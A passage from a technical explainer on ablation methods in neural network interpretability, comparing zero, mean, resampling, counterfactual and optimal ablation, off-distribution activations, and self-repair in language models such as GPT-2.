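|---|---|---|
| Zero, which is also the mean | 1 | 1 |
| A resampled value | 0 | 2 |
| A value from an edited input that always has the opposite sign | 0 | 4 |
| The best constant | 0 (a = 1 or −1) | 1 (a = 0) |

In the first example, only the sign of a varies and the later unit doesn't use it, so the loss of 1 under mean ablation is purely an effect of the abnormal value. The second example is less clear-cut because the later unit does need a to match b. Replacing a with a constant c gives an average squared error of c² + 1, which is at least 1. Resampling doubles this minimum loss because it produces abnormal combinations of a and b, even though +1 and −1 are both normal values for a.

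### Missing and misleading information

Li and Janson describe two ways a replacement value can do harm. It can delete information about the input that later layers use. It can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. The inserted value may make the network respond as if it had received a different input, or it may be inconsistent with the rest of the network's activity and produce a state unlike any seen in training.

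A classifier with two inputs and two labels might rely entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. Without that component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 50%. If the experimenter instead replaces the component's activation with its activation on the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100%.

The loss in this example is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. When the intact network is certain of its answer, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the ablated network gives to that answer. Deletion gives a loss of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69, while substituting the wrong activation gives −ln(0), which is infinite. Yet after that substitution, every activation in the classifier is normal for the other input. Keeping a network within its usual range of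 states therefore doesn't guarantee that an ablation measures only missing information.

### Why the best constant has the smallest loss

Li and Janson prove that no replacement independent of the input can have a smaller loss than the optimal constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so the optimal constant does at least as well as either. It also does at least as well as resampling, which draws the replacement value at random. If we group the trials by the value drawn, each group contains the usual mix of inputs, because the draw didn't depend on the input. Each group's average loss is therefore what the experimenter would get by using that value as a constant throughout, so it can't be smaller than the optimal constant's loss. The overall loss is an average of these group losses, so it can't be smaller either.

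In the a × b example, the two piles correspond to constants of +1 and −1. Each constant gives a loss of 2, so resampling does too, while the constant 0 gives a loss of 1.

The proof requires the replacement to be independent of the input, so it doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the input. Without this condition, the best replacement would be the original activation, with a loss of zero.

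Most networks have no formula for a*. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks, but keep all the weights fixed. The mean is already the best constant when the loss is squared error, the later computation is linear in a, and the factor that multiplies a doesn't vary with a.

### Results on GPT-2

They tested the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. They ablated each of its 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks separately and compared the loss from optimal ablation with the loss from every other method.

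| Method | Average loss per component | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component, a better constant avoids almost nine-tenths of the zero-ablation effect and two-thirds of the mean-ablation effect without giving the network any information about the sentence. Li and Janson attribute this avoidable part entirely to misleading information. The true share could be larger, because gradient descent may not find the best constant.

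Optimal ablation also ranks components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation. This agreement is encouraging because counterfactual ablation was already the most popular task-specific method, but counterfactual ablation isn't a ground truth. The two methods' average losses differ more than eightfold although the median ratio is close to 1, so they must disagree widely about a few components. Those may be the components that handle names, since an activation from an edited sentence can mislead later layers by pointing them to people who do not appear in the original.

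### Whether the smallest loss is the right target

Li and Janson justify their method on the grounds that it measures how well the network could have done without the component. If two replacements are equally uninformative but one does more harm, missing information can't explain the extra harm.

Optimal ablation seems right for measuring the information a component supplies, but a component can contribute something else. The threshold unit stays 100% accurate when any constant above 0.5 and up to 1.5 replaces its drive, so optimal ablation assigns the drive no importance. Zero ablation detects the drive's effect but gives the drive and the signal the same score, so using both methods is more informative than using either alone. A component with a large effect under zero ablation and almost none under optimal ablation is probably permissive, while a large effect under both suggests that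 the component supplies information.

The search could find a constant that works by switching on a mechanism the network doesn't normally use for the task. The measured loss would then be small because of this workaround. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because a network that kept many spare mechanisms would be wasting capacity. That argument is not very reassuring, since later components of language models sometimes offset part of an ablation without retraining.

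Optimal ablation doesn't remove all misleading information either. If every possible value of an activation strongly indicates some particular input, no neutral value exists. One remedy is to train the network with dropout, which sets random units to zero, so that it learns to treat a zero as a missing signal. But this produces a different network, and dropout favors spreading each computation over many components, which makes individual components harder to interpret.

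The loss compares the ablated network's output with the intact network's, not with the correct answers. This makes sense for text, where a dataset shows only one of many possible continuations but the intact network gives a probability for each. However, the loss can never be negative, so an ablation that corrected the network's mistakes would count as damage. In Sprague's experiment, where a second lesion restored a cat's orienting, this measure would show a further change from the cat's behaviour after the first lesion, but not that the change was an improvement.

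### When the choice changes the conclusion

Much of the disagreement between methods has come up in work on circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that are supposed to be enough for a task. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything else in the network. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven such studies and found that no two used the same method, and that small changes in how researchers ablated the rest of the network could substantially change a circuit's score.

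Li and Janson used several ablation methods to judge two circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand. One circuit handles the sentences with names, and the other handles sentences in which a war or a deal begins in one year and has to end in a later one. With optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had losses 29% and 42% lower than the handmade ones. With the other methods, a computer search found smaller circuits whose losses were 84–85% lower on the first task and 70–84% lower on the second. The handmade circuits therefore look fairly close to the best possible under optimal ablation, but very far from it under the other methods. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, which is their own method, since careful study should have found the important components. The argument is a little circular, because the earlier researchers had relied on ablation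 too.

The structure of the dataset explains some of the differences. All the sentences about years follow one template, so a resampled activation comes from the same position in a nearly identical sentence, and resampling does comparatively little harm. The sentences with names follow several templates, so resampling may overwrite the activation at a verb with one from a comma, which damages much more than the information about names.

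Counterfactual ablation avoids this only if the experimenter can edit a sentence without moving its words. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of", for example, shifts every later word by one place. The method that looks best on the names task may be unusable for tasks that need such edits.

#### Grammar units and the control group

The choice of replacement value can also affect the control condition more than the condition of interest. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models. For each phenomenon, they found the 1% of units in the running total whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They ablated these units, or a random 1% as a control, and measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence of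 a pair the higher probability.

| Replacement | Drop in accuracy, selected units | Drop in accuracy, random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points | 5.93 points |
| Mean | 7.88 points | 5.82 points | 2.06 points |

The selected units matter more than random ones under both methods, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude. But the difference is almost two-thirds smaller with mean ablation, entirely because ablating random units then does more harm.

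This is probably because they used an unusual version of mean ablation. They averaged over all units in all layers and put that one number into every ablated unit, instead of giving each unit its own mean. A unit that normally stays near 5 and a unit that normally stays near −5 would both get the same value. This doesn't preserve the constant part of each unit's activity, so it doesn't test whether the variation alone matters.

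In five of the models, the overall mean was within about 0.0001 of zero. Zero and mean ablation were therefore almost the same intervention, and the accuracy drops they caused correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. That agreement is very little evidence of whether the results would hold with a different kind of replacement. The correlation was 0.766 in a Gemma model and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL, where the means are often far from zero. If random ablation did about the same harm as before in the other five models, these two must have lost an average of 14 or 15 more points each to account for the change in the control.

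#### Reasoning heads

Park and colleagues studied which attention heads matter for solving mathematics problems in models trained to reason step by step. In a pilot experiment on a model with 1.5 billion weights, they mean-ablated five heads that had become active through this training and, separately, five that were active only in the original model. Ablating either group lowered the score on a set of competition problems from about 60 to about 50, so mean ablation didn't distinguish the two groups.

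The paper's main experiment used zero ablation because the problems vary so much in length and content that a suitable average is hard to define. On the same set of problems, the score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the original model's heads. The paper interprets a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

A method can separate two groups of heads without measuring the right difference between them. Zeroing, for example, may separate them by the size of their constant output. It can also have drastic effects. When Park and colleagues zeroed heads that they had identified with trivia questions, the model's score fell to exactly zero on all four benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in science. The model probably stopped producing usable answers, as the threshold unit did without its drive, since these heads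 seem unlikely to have contained all its mathematical ability. Mean ablation of the same heads could test this. Zeroing the trivia heads in a larger model, with 7 billion weights, caused no such collapse, and two of the four scores went up.

### When the choice hardly matters

Some conclusions depend on comparisons that would change little under any reasonable replacement value. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether a circuit is specific to its task. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, from five language models, then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on its own task and on the others.

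For circuits made of whole heads and feed-forward blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method of finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits made of single units inside the feed-forward blocks were far more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

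The overlap between the circuits helps explain this robustness. With the first method, the circuits of two different tasks shared 56% of the components that appeared in either. In one model, 17 components were in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of these were feed-forward blocks. If two circuits contain largely the same components, ablating either one does similar harm, whatever replacement value the experimenter uses. The robust conclusion is about specificity, however. Zero and mean ablation can still lead to different conclusions about whether the shared blocks supply information to all six tasks or only a constant that later layers need.

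#### Lesions to weights

An experimenter can also damage a network's weights and let the activations follow. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, did this in five language models with about a billion weights each, and scored the models' writing for symptoms that clinicians look for in people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Each lesion affected one weight matrix in one layer:

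W̃ = W ⊙ M

W is the weight matrix, M is a matrix of the same size, filled randomly with zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by the number in the same position. A weight keeps its value with probability 1 − s, where s is the severity of the lesion. At s = 0.25, about a quarter of the weights become zero.

Unlike zeroing an activation, a partial lesion of this kind leaves the output dependent on the input. Averaged over all possible grids, the matrix's output shrinks to 1 − s times its normal size. Any particular grid also distorts the output, because some inputs lose more of their weights than others. The lesion therefore both weakens the signal and adds interference, two effects that researchers have tried to separate in studies of magnetic stimulation.

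Lesions to attention produced symptoms in 56.8% of responses and lesions to feed-forward blocks in 59.4%, but the mix of symptoms differed. Damage to feed-forward blocks led more often to unclear meaning, stock phrases and drifting off topic. Roll and colleagues obtained similar patterns when they set weights to their mean instead of zero. The weights in such matrices tend to scatter around zero, so the two replacements may have been nearly identical, as in five of the grammar models. Roll and colleagues treat each pattern of symptoms as the result of a stress test, not as a description of what the damaged part normally does.

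Even a complete weight lesion doesn't always silence a component. An attention head uses its query and key matrices to weight each earlier word, and its value and output matrices to set what information it passes on. Zeroing the query or key matrix gives every word the same score, so the head passes on an unweighted average of the information from those words, whereas zeroing the value or output matrix makes it pass on nothing. In a feed-forward block, zeroing any one of the three matrices (gate, up or down) makes the block's output zero.

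Roll and colleagues lesioned all seven kinds of matrix, but at full severity these lesions amount to only three different interventions. They observed that query and key lesions had similar effects, as did value and output lesions. At full severity these similarities must occur whatever each matrix does in the intact model, so only the partial lesions can reveal a difference within each group.

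## Internal states the network never reaches on its own

Resampling replaces an activation with one the network produced, but the rest of the network is still processing the original input, so the combination may never occur in normal use. This was the case on half of the resampled trials in the a × b example.

A mixture like this is off-distribution. If it makes later layers respond in ways they never do on ordinary inputs, the deficit comes partly from that response and partly from the loss of the component.

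### Mixing two normal activations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that such mixtures are hard to avoid. Suppose an activation is a pair of numbers, and the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc with centre c and radius r. An experimenter takes the first number from one activation, c + u, and the second from another, c + v. The distance of the mixture from the centre is

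distance = √(u₁² + v₂²)

If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), both activations lie on the edge of the disc. The mixture is c + (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, or about 1.41 times the radius.

That is the worst case for a disc. If the activations are spread evenly over it, only about 9% of random swaps land outside. Swaps land outside some other shapes more often. For example, if the two numbers are always equal, the activations form a diagonal line, and a swap leaves the line unless both sources have the same value.

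In the general version of the proof, swaps are safe for every pair of activations only if every combination of individually possible values also occurs. Otherwise, an experimenter who swaps one number at a time can eventually assemble a missing combination. A set of activations without dents or holes meets this condition only if it is a box aligned with the axes. The same reasoning applies to whole attention heads, since their outputs together form a longer list of numbers.

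Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common interventions move the activations of language models. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations for two conditions, to turn one condition into the other. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features, and the experimenter replaces the original with this version. Distributed alignment search learns which directions in the activation carry a variable, such as whether a noun is plural, and swaps only the activation along those directions between two inputs.

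Grant and colleagues compared the altered activations with normal ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one set must move to form the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of normal activations, even where the interventions reliably produced the expected output. They conclude that the methods often create abnormal states, but not that the methods are invalid.

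Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, found the same for sparse autoencoders using the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two sets. In a Llama model with a billion weights, the distance between rewritten and real activations was 1.99, compared with 0.22 between two samples of real activations. So anyone who deletes a feature from a rewritten activation should compare the result with the full rewritten version rather than with the untouched network.

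### Harmless and pernicious states

Grant and colleagues call an abnormal state harmless if what is abnormal about it doesn't affect later computation. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a weight matrix W, adding any v for which Wv = 0 doesn't change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. Changes can also have no effect on nonlinear layers. For example, if a layer uses only the sign of a number, replacing 2 with 50 doesn't change its output.

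An abnormal state is pernicious if it activates a pathway that is unused in normal operation and this affects the conclusion. Something similar may have happened in the mice described earlier, where silencing a few hippocampal neurons made previously quiet ones fire. Whether a state is pernicious depends on the claim being tested. If an engineer only wants to know whether an intervention can control the output, the pathway doesn't matter.

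Grant and colleagues built a small network in which mean-difference patching produces the expected answer by the wrong route. It has four inputs and three units, and each unit outputs zero if its sum is negative:

unit 1 = 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5

unit 2 = x₂ − 0.5

unit 3 = x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

The network's score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two normal states. The experimenter subtracts the average class B state from the average class A state, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds this difference to the class B states.

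| State | Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the A states | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

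Both patched states count as class A, as the experimenter hoped. But the first state's score comes entirely from unit 3, which is silent in every normal state. Someone who saw only the score would think the patch had activated the network's usual way of recognising A.

Grant and colleagues suggest correcting the patched state by moving it to the nearest blend of normal A states. The score then falls to zero, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from the abnormal part. But the same correction also brings the second patched state's score to zero, even though that state used unit 1, as the first A state does. Both corrected states are the average of the two A states, which the network doesn't recognise as A. A blend of normal states can itself be abnormal, so this check can't distinguish the two cases here.

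The wrong route can also stay hidden until something else changes. In an extended version of the network, a separate context signal can produce a third answer, C. The first patched state switches to C once the signal exceeds 0.75, but the normal states switch only above 1.25. An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss this difference.

A pernicious state doesn't need a silent unit. In another of their examples, a network computes

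y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄

and answers according to the sign of y. Normally h₁ and h₂ are equal and cancel out, so the answer depends only on the other two. If one input gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1), y is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. Copying only h₂ from the second input to the first gives y = 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. The answer flips as it should if h₂ carried the decision, and every number is within its usual range. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical networks.

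### Checking the distance

Researchers often check an intervention by measuring how far it moves the activation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for a Gemma model. The altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals (1 means they point in the same direction) and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. For pairs of normal activations, the middle 90% of values ran from 0.997 to 1.000 for cosine similarity and from 0.90 to 1.11 for length ratio.

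The lengths are reassuring, but the similarities are less so, because a value of 0.992 would meet the stated limit and still be unusual. Normal activations are also so nearly parallel that cosine similarity may barely reflect differences in what they represent. A better argument in the same paper is that equally large changes at other positions in the text did not have the same effect. This makes general disruption unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that only one position can activate.

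*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, combines a state's distance from the average with the size of the effect. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations. The library labels a distant state harmless if the effect is small and pernicious if the effect is large. But replacing a component that matters should also have a large effect, so this rule could reject correct results. Nadaf calls the rule a partial mitigation.

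Grant and colleagues use their own procedure to test whether the abnormal part of an altered activation matters. They find the normal activations closest to the altered one, estimate the flat surface on which these lie, and isolate the part of the altered activation that sticks out from that surface. They then add this part to other normal activations and classify the abnormality as harmless if the outputs barely change. This test could still miss a pathway that responds to the abnormal part only in a particular context.

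### A benchmark with hidden pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which interventions produce the expected result through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. Each planted unit responds to one direction in a layer's input, and activates only when the input exceeds, by a margin, the furthest it went in that direction on any of the benchmark's prompts. The models' answers to those prompts therefore stay the same.

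The models had to choose the right verb form after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", or the right pronoun after a phrase about a king or a queen. Liu and Chen tried to switch the answer by changing the activation at one word, using full swaps, mean differences and learned directions. After each intervention, they compared the output with the planted pathways on and off. If the intervention produced the expected answer only when the pathways were on, it had worked through the wrong pathways.

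In three of the four designs, the pathway pushes individual units outside their normal range. In the hardest design, it acts through 128 existing units and keeps each one within its normal range, so only the combination of their values is abnormal, as in the example with h₁ and h₂.

The scores below measure how well each detector separated wrong-route successes from genuine ones. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate genuine successes as more suspicious. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

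| Detector | Units leave their normal range | Only the combination is abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest normal activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' procedure | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| How abnormal later layers look | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Restricting later units to their normal range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
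| The same, after moving later layers to nearby normal states | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Among interventions that appeared to succeed on the pronoun task, distance to the nearest normal activation was worse than chance in every model at finding those in which a planted pathway supplied most of the decision. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway can tip the decision after a small change, while the genuine route often needs a larger one. When failed interventions were included, distance scored 0.53 to 0.84 at the same task. Distance can therefore help find disrupted states, but not among interventions that appear successful.

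An unusual activation is also not necessarily misleading. Liu and Chen tested detectors in a small artificial network, setting each to catch 90% of pernicious cases. At that setting, the distance measures also flagged 93–100% of abnormal states that had no effect on later computation, while Grant and colleagues' procedure flagged 4%.

The most successful detectors test whether the decision depends on abnormal activity in later layers. They limit each unit in those layers to the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, run the network again, and measure how much of the decision disappears. This almost guarantees success when the planted units are new, because their normal range is zero and the limit turns them off. In the hardest design, which is a fairer test, first moving later layers to nearby normal states helped in most cases, but on the pronoun task it scored only 0.57 in GPT-2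 and 0.48 in the Qwen model.

(These detectors are themselves a kind of knockout, so compensation by later layers can distort their results too.)

Liu and Chen also ran the range test on unmodified models. With full swaps, mean differences and ordinary learned directions, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on units outside their normal range. This is encouraging for these interventions, but the test detected at most 2.6% of wrong-route successes in the hardest planted design, so abnormal combinations could be common and still go undetected.

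### Learned interventions and training penalties

A search for an intervention that produces a desired effect may select a hidden pathway simply because changing it produces that effect. Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of its successes relied mostly on those pathways in all but the hardest design, where at most 25% did. Searching for an optimal ablation constant carries the same risk.

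Grant and colleagues try to prevent this by adding a penalty while the swap is being learned:

total loss = task loss + ε × penalty

penalty = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

Here ĥ is the activation after the swap, and h* is an average of normal activations that have the variable values the swap should produce. The coefficient ε sets the strength of the penalty. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε brought the swapped activations closer to normal ones without lowering accuracy.

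In a small artificial task, training with only a version of the penalty reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Swaps learned this way also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

However, the penalty shrinks both harmless and pernicious differences, and Grant and colleagues accept that a hidden pathway could still be active at a smaller distance. The target h* is an average, which may itself be an abnormal state, as it was in their three-unit network. The method also needs normal examples of every combination the swap might produce, which they had to generate specially for the language model.

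Liu and Chen instead penalised abnormal activity in later layers. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied mostly on planted pathways from nearly 100% to under 5% for the three easier designs, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred the search from the directions that normally carry the answer, the penalty could not lead it to the genuine route, and 92–100% of the remaining successes still used planted pathways.

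### Removing many components together

Mismatches can multiply when an experimenter replaces several components. Suppose a network has 144 heads and the experimenter replaces k of them with activations from one other input. The number of pairs in which one head reflects the original input and the other reflects the new one is k × (144 − k). Replacing one head creates 143 such pairs, and replacing 72 creates 5,184. Replacing all 144 creates none, because the heads match one another again. (If each replacement comes from a different input, the mismatches never disappear.)

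Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found a result in GPT-2 small that may partly reflect this. They used sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, and measured the gap between the network's scores for the right and the wrong name. Replacing the 26 heads of the known circuit with their activations on an edited sentence reduced the gap by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. Replacing the other 118 heads reduced the gap by 1.44 when the circuit was intact. When the circuit had already been replaced, it widened the gap by 1.08, so a further removal partly restored performance, as in Sprague's cats.

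Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the total effect of a joint replacement is the sum of the individual effects plus an interaction for every group of two or more components. With 26 heads, there are 67,108,837 possible interactions. An interaction doesn't prove that a state is abnormal, since the threshold unit's signal and drive interact in normal use. But they also show that the interaction between one component and the rest tends to grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations, and disappears if the later computation is linear.

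Shapley values are a popular way to divide credit when components interact. They come from game theory, where they share out a team's earnings among its players:

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S + i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other players, n is the number of players, and v(S) is what S earns by itself. Player i receives the average amount it adds when it joins, taken over all the orders in which the team could assemble. *Who Does What in Deep Learning* (2025) applies this to a network, treating its units as the players and its performance as the earnings.

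The threshold unit performs above chance only with both its signal and its drive, so the formula assigns each half of the 50 points. This equal split can't show which of the two carries information.

A head's Shapley value depends mostly on measurements from networks that are already damaged. In a model with 144 heads, removing the head from an otherwise intact network gets only 1/144 of the weight. On average, about half of the other heads are already missing when the head is removed.

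### Removing features from the input

Researchers have studied this problem most closely for a model's inputs, or features. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) criticises the common practice of shuffling one feature among the cases and measuring how much worse the predictions become. If a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy creates records of pregnant men. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's predictions for them depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

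They tested this on simulated data in which they knew each feature's true importance. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, random forests (a method that averages many decision trees) and neural networks ranked both above three other features that were just as important. A linear model ranked them correctly. The mistake requires correlated features and a flexible model, and large neural networks usually meet both conditions.

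Shapley values can repeat the mistake across many combinations. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) generated cases with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1% of cases, the first five features reflected the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five features the most credit.

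The standard method fills in missing features from a random case. Its explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The random cases often had the other hidden value, so the method created new outliers and then ran the model on them.

Hooker and Mentch suggest removing the feature and retraining the model. This avoids impossible cases, but it resembles testing an animal long after a lesion, because it measures what a model can learn to do without the feature. They also suggest choosing replacements that fit the remaining features, an approach that Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) develop further in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. Frye and colleagues' version of the Shapley value does this by averaging over

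p(x′ | x_S)

which is the distribution of complete cases x′ that share the known features x_S. In the outlier experiment, it made far fewer mistakes.

The conditional method's results are also harder to manipulate. Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict income, then adjusted it to suppress its direct use of sex. The original and adjusted models agreed on 98.5% of cases. The standard method assigned no importance to sex in the adjusted model, while the conditional method gave similar explanations for both models because other features still carried information about a person's sex.

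Conditional sampling can give credit to a feature the model never uses. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) tested conditional sampling on a model that ignored one of two correlated features. In more than 30% of cases, it ranked the ignored feature as the most important. The standard method's results, by contrast, changed when the researchers altered the model only where there were no data, even though its predictions on real cases stayed perfect.

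Conditional replacement can also hide a component's role in a network. In the a × b example, the only replacement for a that fits b is the original value, so the loss is zero even though the later unit uses a on every trial.

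## How the rest of an artificial network responds to a removal

When an attention head is ablated, a language model's later layers can make up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Ablating the head changes the running total that these layers receive, so they may produce different outputs within the same run. This involves no new learning, because the model's weights stay fixed while it processes a sentence.

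### Direct and total effects

The last step of a language model turns the running total into a score, or logit, for every possible next word. Apart from a rescaling just before this step, the correct word's score is a sum with one term for each component. A head's direct effect is its term in that sum. Its total effect is how much the score falls when an experimenter ablates the head and lets every later component recompute its output. Self-repair is the direct effect minus the total effect.

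Suppose an early head adds 3 to the correct word's score, a later head subtracts 1 in response, and the rest of the network adds 4, so the score is 6. If the early head is removed, the later head stops subtracting and the score is 4. The early head's direct effect is 3, its total effect is 2, and the self-repair is the difference, 1.

A different network could produce the same three numbers. Its later head might do nothing while the early head works, and add 1 when the early head's output is missing. This later head is a backup, whereas the one in the first network is a suppressor.

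| What the experimenter does | Score with a suppressor | Score with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 | 4 + 3 + 0 = 7 |
| Removes the early head | 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 | 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 |
| Removes the early head and holds the later one at its normal output | 4 + 0 − 1 = 3 | 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 |
| Removes only the later head | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

Holding the later head at its normal output recovers the direct effect of 3 in both networks. The networks differ only in the last row, where removing the suppressor raises the score and removing the backup leaves it unchanged.

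With a suppressor, the deficit of 2 accurately measures what the early head contributes to the intact network, because the head's gain of 3 always brings a loss of 1. With a backup, the early head contributes the full 3, so the deficit understates its contribution.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Kevin Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while working out the circuit GPT-2 small uses for sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. Heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, others did more of the copying, and the researchers called those backup name movers.

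Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this again. Removing three name movers lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal outputs after the removal cost another 0.57, so their response really did reduce the deficit. (That is about half of the 1.11 by which their direct contribution rose, perhaps because other heads respond to the backups in turn.)

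If a backup head does nothing in the intact network, it cannot be told apart from an irrelevant head there. Gong and colleagues therefore ranked heads by how much more effect ablating them had after the name movers were removed. This ranking identified the known backups with a score of 0.94 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen because their removal did similar damage, the score was 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

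McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a model with 7 billion weights that had been trained without dropout. Wang's team had suspected that dropout caused the backups in the network they studied. McGrath's team gave their model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and resampled one attention layer at a time. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before, which they compared to the Hydra growing new heads. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lowered the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

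In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several model families, using ordinary text. The rest of the network compensated on average for the loss of many later heads, but the amount of this self-repair varied enormously from word to word. It sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct word's score.

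Some of this happened without any later head or neuron responding. Before computing the scores, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. If removing a head shrinks the total, the model divides by a smaller number, which magnifies every other contribution. When the replacement has no direct effect of its own, the result is

change in score = (S ÷ S′ − 1) × score − (S ÷ S′) × direct effect

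where S is the size before the ablation and S′ the size after it. With a score of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and S ÷ S′ = 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in size has hidden more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. The rescaling also depends on what replaces the head's output. On the words where one head in a small model mattered most, the running total shrank in 91% of cases under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zeroing. They had first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in the model, but came to suspect that some of it is a by-product of pushing the network off-distribution.

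They also found individual neurons that behave like the suppressor. In one Llama model, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last feed-forward block made up for at least a tenth of a head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But the responsive neurons changed with the text, and for a head in a smaller model, no single neuron ranked among the ten most responsive in more than 16% of cases. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clean explanation.

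### Ablations as doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation already oppose the signal in the intact network, and that the ablation merely releases this opposition. A single deletion can't test this idea, because a suppressor and a backup can produce the same deficit, so they varied the signal in steps.

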